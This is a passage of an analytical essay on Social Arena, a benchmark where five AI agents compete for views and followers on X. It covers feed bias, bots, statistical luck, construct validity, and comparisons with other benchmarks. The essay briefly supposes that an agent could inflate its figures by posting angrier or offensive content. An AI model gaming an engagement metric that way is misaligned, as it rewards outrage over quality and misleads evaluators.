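| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% (not significant) |

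The percentages are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Some averages also combined very different results for left- and right-leaning personas. Toxic content increased by 80.3% for left-leaning personas but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones. Compared with Following, For You showed right-leaning personas 17.0% less left-leaning content, but it showed left-leaning personas 22.3% more right-leaning content.

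Changing the displayed age, gender or location had little effect on average. It did seem to matter for some personas, in different directions. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues treat these persona-level results as exploratory.

For Social Arena, the audit's main lesson is that the feed favoured some subjects over others. In late 2024, For You displayed more political argument, but not more posts on subjects such as how storms are named. If the same held in early 2026, an agent could have raised its figures by becoming angrier without writing any better. But the audit took place around an election and before X rewrote the system, and it measured what new readers received, not how many people saw a new author's posts. Authors with many followers had a similar share of both feeds, but that doesn't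 mean newcomers had an equal chance, because the audit's accounts had picked whom to follow from X's own suggestions, which probably favour established authors.

### When attention is organic

Followers and views are most informative when they reflect organic traction, meaning growing attention from people who weren't paid or told to give it. X's API, however, counts any view that didn't come from an advertisement as organic, so a view from a bot or a member of Arcada Labs would qualify.

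Bots are the clearest case to exclude because they aren't people, but they are hard to spot in the totals. The bot accounts in the audit liked posts and followed authors for more than three weeks, pausing as a human would so that X wouldn't suspend them. They would have looked like new readers to the authors they followed. Social Arena's accounts had so few followers in February that one person could have looked through every follower's profile for bots in an afternoon. The "Automated" label would help identify only bots whose operators obey the rules.

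Followers who came from the benchmark's website are people, and a link does not instruct them to follow, so their attention can be organic by this definition. But they may be interested in the contest itself and might have followed the agent whatever it wrote. X has many such people. Fischer and Mills (2026), in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, describe X as a meeting place for people who work on AI or follow it closely, though they are a tiny part of a network that had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026.

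These followers are best counted as a sign of interest in Social Arena rather than in an agent's posts. If the site gave all five accounts the same prominence, these followers would raise every total by a similar amount and barely affect the comparison. If it listed the accounts by rank, the leader would probably get more clicks and extend its lead. Knowing when followers arrived would help identify them, since a jump on the day a news article appeared would most likely be due to the article.

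Views gained by replying to celebrities also come from people whom nobody paid or directed. But the celebrity drew the crowd, and the views stop when the agent stops replying. They become evidence of traction only if some of those readers go on to follow the agent or react to its original posts. X displays a view count on each post, so anyone with the account names could add up the views on original posts and on replies separately. If only the replies were gaining views, the agent would not yet have an audience of its own.

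## The early results and the part luck could play

### The February standings

The Decoder published the only known standings in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 led with about 86,000 views since the contest began, followed by GPT 5.2 with about 83,000. Gemini 3 Pro, GLM 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast were far behind, though the article's text doesn't include their view totals. The Grok account nevertheless had the most followers, 76. The Decoder judged that no agent had gained significant organic traction.

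The date of these figures is uncertain. The contest began on January 15, so an article from February would have appeared 17 to 44 days into it. Twenty-eight days, or February 12, is a convenient middle value.

There is no record of new models joining Social Arena. Arcada Labs may have added some, since *Prediction Arena* reports that four newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, joined its trading contest on March 6. The October 2026 ranking in *SocialArena* (2026) is from a different benchmark with almost the same name, in which human judges compare 15 models in pairs.

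### How small the numbers are

| Days since the start | Hourly cycles | Claude's views per cycle | Grok's new followers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 408 | 211 | 4.5 |
| 28 | 672 | 128 | 2.7 |
| 44 | 1,056 | 81 | 1.7 |

Claude's agent probably didn't post in every cycle, so its views per post may have been higher. If it posted 300 times, the average would be about 287.

The account's followers can't have supplied all 86,000 views. It had at most 76 followers, the number Grok's account had, which was the most of any. Even if all 76 had followed it from the first hour and seen every post once, and the agent had posted once in every cycle for 28 days, that would make only about 51,000 views. The account had to build its following, and few people see everything an account posts, so strangers probably supplied most of the views. Hardly any of them became followers, since the account had at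 least 1,100 views for each follower it gained.

Getting almost no response was normal for people too. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied 852 million tweets from February 2015, all with links to popular English-language websites. More than half of the 51 million users who posted them had at least 100 followers, so Grok's account would have been in the lower half. Tweets by users with around 100 followers typically got no retweets. The average across all tweets was about two retweets, but a small number of very successful tweets raised it, and fewer than 3% reached ten.

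Many of those users had been able to collect followers for years, which puts the agents at a disadvantage in the comparison. The users in the sample also had more followers than Twitter users in general, and the network has changed a lot since 2015. A fairer baseline would be new accounts that people opened in the same week and used about as often. The Decoder mentions no such accounts. Without them, it is hard to tell whether 76 followers is poor or fairly ordinary for an unknown account in its first weeks.

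### What a lead of 3,000 views is worth

Claude led GPT 5.2 by about 3,000 views, or 3.6%. The Decoder rounded both totals, so the true lead could be from about 2.4% to 4.8%. At 128 views per cycle, Claude's account collected 3,000 views in about a day.

A single post could also have accounted for Claude's lead. Suppose Claude's agent wrote 300 posts, of which 297 got 140 views each and three got 14,800 each. The total would be about 86,000 views, with just over half coming from those three posts. With no change in skill, the same agent would get about 71,000 views in a month with two such hits and about 101,000 in a month with four. One hit more or less changes the total by nearly five times Claude's lead.

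The general formula needs only the average number of views per post, *μ*, and the standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely posts vary around that average. If *n* posts succeed or fail independently, their variances add up, so the total has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. The expected total is *nμ*. Dividing one by the other gives the relative error:

Relative error of the total = *σ* ÷ (*μ*√*n*)

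In the example, *σ* is about five times *μ*. With 300 posts, the relative error is 5 ÷ √300, or about 29%, which is roughly 25,000 views on a total of 86,000. The ratio of 5 is an assumption. The Decoder gives neither the number of posts nor the way views varied between them, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values:

| Ratio of *σ* to *μ* | 100 posts | 300 posts | 600 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
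| 2 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 58% | 41% |

Every value in the table is more than twice Claude's lead.

The difference between two accounts' totals has a larger error than either total, because luck affects both. With a 29% error on each total, the error in the difference is √2 times as large, about 41%, or 34,500 views. Two equally good accounts would then finish at least 3,000 views apart in about 93% of contests. If both wrote another 300 posts, the one behind would overtake the leader 47% of the time. Each agent would have to write about 148,000 posts for a 3.6% lead to fall outside the range that chance produces in 95% of cases. At one post an hour, that would take nearly 17 years.

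These percentages are based on a bell curve, which only roughly approximates the totals when a few posts supply half the views. They also depend on posts being independent, which an account's posts aren't. A reader who likes one post is more likely to see the next, and an agent may write ten posts in a row about the same football match. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many posts. If it is only 0.01 between any two posts by the same account, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4, and the relative error doubles to 58%.

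Something similar happened in Arcada Labs' trading contest. *Prediction Arena* reports that the account of a newer Grok model lost 9% in a single session on February 11, because several bets that looked separate were related and went against it at the same time, much like one large bet.

The gap between the top two agents and the other three is better evidence of a real difference, though how much better depends on its size. Suppose one of the three had half as many views as Claude. With the 29% error, a gap that large would appear between two equal accounts about one time in ten, and more often between the best and worst of five equal accounts. If "far behind" means a tenth as many views, chance is a much less likely explanation.

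Even then, the cause could be something other than social skill. One agent may have replied to popular posts more often than another. The agents also wrote about different subjects. According to The Decoder, Claude's agent wrote mostly about sport and Gemini's about technical AI topics, which probably interest fewer people.

### One leader in views, another in followers

Chance alone would usually put different accounts first in views and in followers, so the standings are weak evidence that Claude was better at reaching people and Grok at keeping them. If five equal accounts are ranked at random by views and then separately at random by followers, the leader in views has a one in five chance of also leading in followers. Different accounts therefore lead the two rankings 80% of the time.

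Views and followers are correlated, since most people see a post before they follow its author, and this makes it less likely that different accounts will lead in the two. Suppose that in half of all contests a single lucky post brings one account both the most views and the most followers, and in the other half the two rankings are independent. Different accounts would then lead in 40% of contests. If the two rankings always agreed, the figure would be zero. For Social Arena, a figure between 40% and 80% seems plausible, which is common enough that a split doesn't need a special explanation.

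Grok also led in followers, but it had only 76. If people decide independently whether to follow an account, chance typically moves a count of that size by about √76, or 9, in either direction. Grok's lead would clearly exceed chance only if the runner-up had about 53 followers or fewer, and The Decoder doesn't give the runner-up's total. The gap would need to be even larger if followers come in groups, for instance when one person recommends an account to friends.

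Luck may not be the only explanation. Grok's account gained more followers than Claude's from far fewer views, and it wrote mostly about Elon Musk and space travel, which have many devoted fans on X. Some people may also have followed it because they were curious about Grok. The February totals aren't enough to separate these explanations from luck.

### Experiments on luck in popularity

On a real network, events happen only once, so nobody can see how popular an account would have become with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market in parallel. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

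Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the website randomly assigned each of them to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference came from chance and from visitors copying each other.

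The experiment measured a song's quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. Better songs also did better on average in the eight worlds. Top songs seldom flopped and weak ones seldom became hits, but otherwise a song could end up almost anywhere. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who saw no counts.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of all downloads across the 28 possible pairs of their eight worlds. The differences were larger than those between groups of visitors who had chosen independently, and they grew further in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, while songs of medium quality had the least predictable ranks.

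Social Arena is like one of these eight worlds, with no others to compare it to. X is closer to the second experiment than to the first, because its feed ranks posts by predicted reactions. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than on their website, where visitors could take part only once and couldn't share opinions. But when an account has fewer than 80 followers, readers see very few other people's choices to copy. In February, the agents' luck probably depended more on who happened to see their posts than on readers copying each other. Copying would matter more if the accounts grew.

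Two equally good accounts could end up with very different follower counts just because people copy earlier followers' choices. In a simple model, each account starts with one follower, and every new follower chooses between them with probabilities equal to their current shares of followers. An account with three of the four existing followers has a 75% chance of getting the fifth. Every possible division of the final total is equally likely, so in about two thirds of runs one account ends up with at least twice as many followers as the other. The model exaggerates the effect because real readers also look at the posts.

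False popularity can have lasting effects too. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking in a song market and let 12,207 people listen and download. Most songs then became as popular or unpopular as the false ranking showed, though this did not hold for the market as a whole. If Social Arena's website displayed a ranking during the contest, a lucky early lead could have attracted real followers in the same way.

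Martin and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked how well anyone could predict success on Twitter. They wrote success as *s* = *f*(*q*) + *ε*, where *q* is skill in a broad sense, including the appeal of the content, and *ε* is luck. If someone knew the skill behind every tweet exactly, the part of the variation that remained would be luck:

Share due to luck = average variance among tweets of equal skill ÷ variance among all tweets = 1 − *R*²

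*R*² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains. It is 1 if skill decides everything and 0 if luck does. Nobody can observe skill directly, so Martin and colleagues substituted everything they could measure about tweets and their authors. They trained statistical models on the first three weeks of their data and tested them on the last week, using only information from before each tweet went out.

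| Information available to the model | *R*² for the number of retweets |
|---|---|
| The tweet's content, including the past success of the link in it | Well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| The author's past success as well | 0.42 for all tweets, 0.48 for those with complete data |

Even the best model left more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that could be skill the data didn't capture, and Martin and colleagues don't rule out that better data or methods would explain more. But a model that used only the author's past success did almost as well as the one that used everything, which they take as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random. They also simulated tweets spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users that they knew everything about. Much better predictions were possible there in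 principle, but small errors in judging quality, or slight differences in quality between items, quickly made the predictions worse.

The best predictor in the study was an account's past success, which the new accounts in Social Arena didn't have when it began. The content of posts, where one would expect two language models to differ, predicted very little. This makes it risky to infer much about a model from how well any one of its posts did.

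Luck does average out over many posts, though, which counts in favour of a test like Social Arena. An earlier study that Martin and colleagues discuss explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, yet its predictions were almost perfect on average (*R*² of about 0.98). If lasting differences between accounts explain a share *r* of the variation in views per post, and the luck of each post is independent, their share of the variation in totals over *n* posts is:

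Share due to lasting differences = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Over 300 posts, lasting differences would account for 75% of the variation between totals if *r* were 1%, but only 23% if it were 0.1%. So a month of posts could be enough to reveal large differences between accounts, even if luck mostly determines how each post does. No one has published an estimate of *r* for Social Arena, but anyone with the view counts of all the posts could make one.

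Watts is an author of all three studies, so they corroborate one another less than studies by three separate teams would. They also concern songs and links, which people choose or pass on one at a time. When people follow an account, they are deciding what to see in future, and skill may play a larger part in that decision.

### A test that could separate skill from luck

The biggest weakness of Social Arena's design is that each model had only one account. More posts from that account would make the results depend less on luck with any single post, but they wouldn't show whether the account did well because of the model or for some other reason. A catchy account name or an early repost by someone well known could affect all of the account's later results. With several accounts per model, Arcada Labs could measure how much results vary between accounts run by the same model, then check whether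 the differences between models are larger.

Even a few accounts per model would help. If two models are equal, one particular model has an even chance of coming out ahead when each has one account, but only a 1 in 70 chance that all its accounts beat all of the other's when each has four. Measuring the size of a difference takes more accounts. If accounts with the same model vary by 58% around their average, as in the calculation with slightly correlated posts, ten accounts per model would be enough to detect a difference in views of roughly 50% or more. Detecting a 3.6% difference would take about 2,000 accounts per model, which would hardly be worth the effort.

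Running ten accounts for each of the five models would be practical. At X's August price of $0.015 for a post without a link, hourly posting from 50 accounts for 28 days would cost about $500, plus the cost of running the models. X would probably have to approve that many automated accounts, and it might mistake ten similar ones for a spam network.

The test would also need human participants, such as ten volunteers with new accounts and the same tools and post limit as the AI agents, to show what a beginner can achieve in a month. Professional social media managers could form a second group, since beating them would be a much greater achievement than beating beginners. A third group worth adding is accounts where a simple program posts news headlines every hour. If the AI agents gained no more followers than these accounts, their choice of words and subjects would have made little difference.

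All the accounts should start and finish on the same dates, which Arcada Labs should announce in advance. X's limit on automated replies came into force on February 23, and in July the company spent 24 hours posting live updates about a campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). An agent that started in August would have faced different conditions from one that started in January, so their totals wouldn't be comparable. A fixed end date also prevents anyone from stopping the contest when a favourite is ahead. In the trading contest, the leader after the first 34 days did not finish first.

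The instructions should stay fixed too. Arcada Labs repeatedly adjusted the shared prompt for its trading contest after seeing where models failed, according to *Prediction Arena*. That is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but if the prompt changes during a contest, the results before and after come from different tests. Arcada Labs should also choose one main measure beforehand, such as followers gained or views of original posts. When views, likes and followers are all shown, several of five equally good agents can each lead on a different measure by chance. Arcada Labs could also keep the account names off its website until the end, so that visitors to the site don't follow the accounts.

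Arcada Labs should publish a 95% confidence interval for each result, based on the variation between accounts with the same model. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Arena, another evaluator, writes that it has always published confidence intervals with its scores and shown the ties they imply. By that convention, Claude and GPT 5.2 would probably have shared first place for views in February.

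## Whether winning an audience measures taste and social skill

A larger contest, with many accounts per model, could show which model draws the most attention on X, but not whether attention is a sign of taste or social skill. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. A bathroom scale gives precise, repeatable readings, but it is a poor test of height, even though tall people tend to weigh more.

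### Four qualities that are easy to confuse

Arcada Labs lists taste as a heading on its website but doesn't define it. Design Arena's *Methodology* comes closest to a definition when it describes the aim of exploring whether AI can exhibit taste "as measured by human judgement". On its front page, Design Arena goes further and promises that millions of votes reveal which models "actually have taste". It is more useful to define taste as the ability to tell better work from worse, and to choose the better when making something, than as whatever voters prefer. Under the voter definition, Design Arena's promise would be true by definition, and no vote could be mistaken.

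On this definition, an account that posts one well-chosen photograph of a bridge each day has taste even if nobody looks at it, while one that posts crude insults about politicians can have three million followers and no taste. Whoever writes the insults may still be very good at a different skill, guessing what those followers will laugh at.

The Decoder uses the phrase "culturally fluent" without explaining it. Researchers use a similar term, cultural competence, which Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) define in *SocialCC* as the ability to apply cultural knowledge effectively in real interactions. They tested eight models on 3,060 human-written scenarios about encounters in 60 countries. *SocialCC* reports a significant gap between what the models knew about cultures and what they used in conversation. On X, a model could recognise a footballer's nickname but lack the fluency to avoid joking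 with it an hour after the player breaks a leg.

Social intelligence is broader. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Arcada Labs, defines it as the ability to infer one's own and other people's mental states and act appropriately in the situation, while staying in role. This definition includes a consistent persona, but a model can keep a consistent persona without the other abilities, or have them without keeping one, as the table's invented examples illustrate.

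| Quality | What it means for an account on X | Someone who has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Telling strong posts from weak ones and publishing the strong ones | A photographer with a fine eye who insults everyone who replies |
| Cultural fluency | Using a community's references and customs at the right moment | A writer who gets every football joke right, in a different voice each week |
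| Consistent persona | Keeping a recognisable voice, interests and character over time | An automated account that reports the temperature every morning in the same grumpy tone |
| Social intelligence | Working out what other people think and feel, and responding well | A helpdesk worker who calms angry customers in dull prose |

### The argument from audience to taste

Arcada Labs has not published an argument that leads from audience figures to taste. It would need something like these premises:

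1. People respond more to better posts, so the audience figures track the quality of the posts.
2. The differences between the accounts come from the models.
3. The quality that draws an audience is taste or cultural fluency.

If all of these premises hold, the model whose account wins the largest audience has the most taste or cultural fluency. But each premise is true only to a degree, and the errors add up. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between a model's taste and the appeal of its writing, between that appeal and the quality of what the account publishes, and between that quality and the size of the audience. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) If the errors at each step are independent, the correlation between taste and audience size is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Taste would then account for only about 12% of the variation in audience size.

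#### Better posts and bigger audiences

Readers on X spend their own time and have no reason to flatter an agent. A large crowd with varied interests may also notice merits that a single expert would miss. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-making models, describes large collections of anonymous votes as "the closest proxy to real-world user satisfaction". The song-market experiments also weakly support the premise, since the best songs rarely did poorly.

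An agent's audience may not reflect its taste and social skill, because people can respond only to posts they see, and both luck and X's feed affect which ones those are. All five agents face the same feed, so luck should average out over enough posts and accounts, but the effect of any steady preference in the feed would remain. If the feed favours arguments over explanations, for example, a model that tends to write arguments would gain in every rerun.

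Likes per view would be a fairer measure than views, because it compares how people react to posts they have seen. It still wouldn't be fully fair, because X tries to show each post to the people most likely to react to it.

#### The model's share of the result

The five agents shared a prompt and a schedule, so the model is the most natural explanation for any lasting difference between them. Early accidents could also contribute, and the prompt may suit some models better than others.

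When Arena ranks models by their work as agents, it gets around the problem with the prompt by randomly varying the parts of the harness and estimating how much each choice adds to the result. Arcada Labs could do something similar by writing five versions of the system prompt, running every model with each, and averaging the results. A model that beat the others with only one wording would then gain little from it.

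It is also unclear how much of an account's success to credit to the model. If Claude's account drew more views than Gemini's because of its subject, Claude presumably chose that subject, so in one sense it earned the views. But a popular subject can draw more views than a niche one even if the niche posts are better written. Arcada Labs should count the choice of subject if it wants to measure judgment about what a crowd wants, but compare posts on the same subject if it wants to measure how well a model writes.

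#### What draws readers

The best defence of the last premise is that a social network has no set of correct answers, so readers' responses are the only possible proof of cultural fluency. Whether a joke fits a community depends largely on how its members react to it, and a comedian whose audiences never laugh has little claim to good timing.

However, readers also respond to anger, fame, novelty and flattery, and some may follow an agent just to see what a bot will do next. An agent can even gain views from a failure of cultural fluency. If it made a cheerful joke about a plane crash, thousands of people might share the post in disgust, and the agent would rise in the standings.

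A defender can answer that knowing what a crowd enjoys is part of cultural fluency, even when the crowd enjoys insults. This supports the premise for cultural fluency but not for taste. It also limits the claim to the audience the agent won, since an agent that pleases fans of Elon Musk might do badly among gardeners.

On Chatbot Arena, Arena's older and much larger test, which ranks language models by users' votes, popularity with voters evidently differed from reputation in use. Goedecke writes in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that the ranking had not matched people's views of which models were strongest for at least a year. The mismatch arose even though voters compared answers side by side without knowing which model wrote them, a far more controlled setting than a feed on X. Public opinion about the strongest models could also be wrong.

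### The agents' subjects

By February, four of the agents had recognisable interests. Grok's were Musk and space travel, Claude's was sports, and Gemini's was technical AI topics. The Decoder reports that GPT 5.2 had a "current obsession" with animal behaviour, but gives no subject for GLM 4.7.

If all the agents saw the same trends each hour, trends alone can't explain why they posted about different subjects. The Decoder connects Grok's subjects to earlier reports that xAI had adjusted the model to favour things Musk likes. If that is the cause, Grok's choice of subjects reflects xAI's decision and shows very little about taste. Separate instructions for each agent or an early success with one subject could also have caused the differences.

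Interests are only part of a persona. An account that posts only football results is consistent but has no character, and a good columnist can write about a different subject every week and remain recognisable. A persona also has to persist, and the word "current" suggests that the GPT agent's interest might not last.

Arcada Labs could test for a persona without counting followers. It could collect posts in which all five agents comment on the same event, remove the account names, and ask regular readers to match the posts to the accounts. Readers who guessed would be right 20% of the time, so a much higher rate would mean the agents had distinct voices.

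Arcada Labs could test whether the subjects come from the models by starting a second account for each of the five, at small expense. If each new account settled at random on one of ten equally likely subjects, the chance that at least three would match the older account with the same model would be under 1%. Three matches would therefore be strong evidence that the interests come from the models or from instructions specific to each agent.

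### A contest with an answer

Arcada Labs' trading contest is the best available comparison, because it used the same five models over almost the same weeks. *Prediction Arena* covers 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The five models and an early version of Grok 4.20 each started with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The agents traded every 15 to 45 minutes in 29 series of markets, which Arcada Labs chose from seven categories, including finance, politics, sport and weather. No agent could put more than 15% of its account into one market. An agent's score was its cash plus what it could get by selling its positions immediately.

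Contracts on Kalshi pay $1 if the predicted event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs *c* dollars and the event has a probability of *p*, the buyer's expected profit before fees is:

Expected profit = *p* × (1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *p* − *c*

An agent therefore can't make much money just by being right about things everyone expects. If it pays $0.99 for a near certainty, it gains at most one cent. If it pays $0.20 for an event that really has a 35% chance, it can expect to gain 15 cents, because it knows something the other traders don't.

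The six agents' final returns ranged from −16.0% to −30.8%. The last two columns of Kalshi figures in the table below show how much of the starting $10,000 each agent lost after February 14 and how many bets it won among those it held to the end.

| Model | Return after 34 days | Return after 57 days | Change over the last 23 days | Settled bets won | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
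| GLM 4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | −8.8 points | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −4.4% | −20.0% | −15.6 points | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT 5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | −8.6 points | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | −18.7 points | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | −5.2 points | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | −4.0 points | 15.4% | 0.00% (no trades) |

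GLM 4.7 moved from second place to first in the ranking, although it won fewer than a third of its settled bets, and Claude fell from third to fourth. Over the last 23 days alone, the two agents that had lost the most by February 14 lost the least, and the early leader, Grok 4.20, lost more than any agent except Claude.

*Prediction Arena* attributes the spread in returns to systematic differences between the models, not to "market luck". The near reversal makes that hard to accept in full. Some agents may have traded less by then, since the paper mentions that the decision to keep trading at all also mattered in the later weeks. But if 34 days of trading with real money were such a poor guide to the next 23, a few weeks of views on X are probably a poor guide to the next few weeks too.

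From February 9, the six models also traded on Polymarket, a rival exchange, where they could search all the markets instead of using a fixed list. They lost only 1.1% there on average. The paper gives an average Kalshi return of −22.6% for the same four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures, where the average Kalshi loss was 13.8% by February 14 and 24.0% by the end. A safer comparison is the Kalshi loss after February 14, which was about 12% of the money the models had left, still roughly ten times their loss on Polymarket.

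The paper does not establish whether the agents chose better markets on Polymarket or found more favourable prices there. They also traded less on Polymarket, making about 17 trades a day combined, compared with 51 a day on Kalshi over the whole contest. Grok 4.1 Fast finished last on Kalshi but had the best return of the six on Polymarket because it never traded there. Not trading may have been prudent, but the resulting return doesn't measure forecasting skill.

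Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, made no trades on Kalshi in its three days in the contest, and gained 6.02% on Polymarket with simulated money. Three days is far too short to rank it, but if changing the exchange can make an inactive agent trade, moving from X to another social network could easily change the ranking of the agents in Social Arena.

### What a settled bet provides

A thermometer reading settles a bet on the temperature in New York, so an agent can't win the bet by writing persuasively. Popularity can't be checked against an outside fact in this way. If a dull post gets 10,000 likes, no later measurement will show that the readers were wrong.

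The market price also adjusts for difficulty. Social Arena has no equivalent, so a post about Musk and a post about storm names compete on raw views even though Musk has a much larger ready-made audience. Arcada Labs could make a similar adjustment by predicting how many views a typical post would get, given its subject, its hour and the size of the account, and then scoring the difference between actual and predicted views. A storm post that got 140 views instead of an expected 60 would earn 80 points, and a Musk post that got 300 instead of an expected 400 would lose 100. The research on Twitter suggests the predictions would be rough, but they would stop an agent from winning merely by choosing a popular subject.

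Still, an objective outcome doesn't guarantee that a test measures what its makers intended. *Prediction Arena* was meant to test forecasting across many fields. Only 5 of its 29 series were about weather, yet weather made up 71% to 97% of each agent's settled positions, probably because many temperature markets settle every day while a championship market settles once a year. *Prediction Arena* acknowledges that its Kalshi contest largely tested weather forecasting. Returns also depended on other skills, such as deciding how much to bet and when to sell.

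The paper's abstract claims "objective ground truth that cannot be gamed or overfitted". The thermometer readings were objective, but the list of markets determined which ability they tested. X's counts are just as definite, but its users and feed similarly influence what an agent has to be good at.

### Votes, experts and known answers

#### Side-by-side votes

Design Arena has much better control over what people compare. A user types a request, and the site sends it to four models chosen at random. The user sees two results side by side, without the models' names, and picks one, then does the same with the other two. Next, the user compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, and a fifth vote breaks the tie for second place. All five votes count equally.

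The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength *s* such that:

Probability that model *i* beats model *j* = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

An algorithm adjusts the models' strengths until they fit the wins and losses, and the site displays each model's rating as 400 × log₁₀(*s*), where *s* is its strength. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. Design Arena usually treats a rating as preliminary until the model has about 200 comparisons. Even then, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

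This design removes many of the doubts about Social Arena, because every model gets the same request and the same chance to be seen, and nobody votes for a famous name. But a single vote still mixes taste with something else, and users disagree about what voters reward. When grace77 launched the site on Hacker News, the user Michelangelo11 complained that the prettiest entry often beat the one that best followed the request. In one contest for a website in the brutalist style, which is deliberately plain and severe, the winner was bright magenta and yellow. Another user, willbeddow, had the opposite complaint, that people comparing images always choose the one that follows the request more closely, whatever they think of its looks.

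The team replied that people can quickly say which of two designs they prefer but often can't explain why, and that their answers get worse when a site asks for more. Design Arena therefore collects many reliable preferences but few explanations for them.

Michelangelo11 also pointed out that voters can only choose among the models' designs, so the best of four mediocre designs still wins. Adding a human design to the comparison solves this, and the team tried it. In August 2025, grace77 reported that beating the models was still trivial for a human designer.

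For Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes on work for 33 real client briefs. The human designs won 74% of their comparisons and Claude Fable 5.2 won 73%, with overlapping confidence intervals, while an undisclosed system called Gestalt won 90%. Contra Labs also scored the designs against a written list of criteria, and the models' scores correlated at 0.94 with the designers' ratings. So experts seem able to put much of their taste in design into words, at least when the aim is to rank models.

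*SlopBench* (2026) tests writing by showing visitors two texts written for the same scenario and having them mark the sloppier one, or both. The 18 models had between 142 and 181 recorded comparisons each. People may agree more easily on what is bad than on what is good, so this is a promising way to test taste in posts. But *SlopBench* uses the votes only as exploratory evidence, because the records of older votes don't include the exact texts the visitor saw. Its counts are also inconsistent, since the accepted votes imply 260 more results than the models' records contain.

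#### Social media tasks with known answers

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents understand social media but does not require them to win followers. The benchmark has 17,869 questions across eight tasks and a database of more than 9 million posts. In some tasks, the agent predicts how a particular user will react to a post, what the user will feel, or what comment the user will write. In others, it recommends posts, answers questions about them, spots false claims, or detects or summarises events.

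Several of SoMe's tasks have objectively correct answers. When an agent predicts whether a user liked a post, its answer is right or wrong regardless of its style. An agent trying to win an audience has to make such predictions all the time, so SoMe tests a part of social skill that Social Arena can only test indirectly.

Xue and colleagues tested 13 models, all now long out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 54.33 out of 100, just ahead of the much smaller Qwen3-32B with 53.98. The best score was 67.03 for predicting users' behaviour but only 45.94 for predicting their emotions. Qwen3-32B's average may be slightly too high because the model helped produce the reference answers for four of the tasks, though professional annotators checked them. But it also came first in predicting behaviour, where the answers came from real users' records.

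A high score on SoMe would not show that a model can write a good post, because judging what people will like does not require the ability to create it. Many people, for example, can tell which jokes their friends will like without being able to write one.

#### Judges who explain their votes

SocialArena comes closer to testing social behaviour itself. Wang and colleagues give models written scenes and have each model write a character's private thoughts and next words or actions. In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café. One has just raised money for a successful company, and the other is tired and facing a reorganisation at work. A model playing the successful colleague has to notice the tension and say something kind that doesn't sound like pity.

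The benchmark has 5,702 such scenes, and Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators. At least three annotators compared each pair of anonymous answers and had to explain their choices, which produced 17,676 votes on 15 models. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest with similar scores, and rankings varied with the kind of social situation.

The explanations are more informative than the ranking. Six of the ten most common themes were about behaviour, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that models are worse at acting well than at understanding the people involved. Annotators may also notice clumsy replies more easily than wrong inferences. Comments on role-playing were fairly evenly split between praise and criticism, while comments on reasoning about people and on behaviour were overwhelmingly negative. A model can evidently stay in character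 and still handle the situation badly, so even a perfectly consistent persona in Social Arena would be weak evidence of social intelligence.

SocialArena also has limits. A language model from the Qwen family wrote the scenes, and a Qwen model came second. Each test covers only one turn of a conversation, so it can't show whether a model keeps a friendship going for a month, which a contest on X could in principle show.

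Another weakness of Social Arena's audience figures is that they measure only an agent's results, not how it got them. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents schedule meetings and negotiate purchases for a user, and receive one score for what they achieved and another for how carefully they went about it. With both scores, an evaluator can tell a lucky bargain from a competent negotiation.

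### Public contests as a way to get attention

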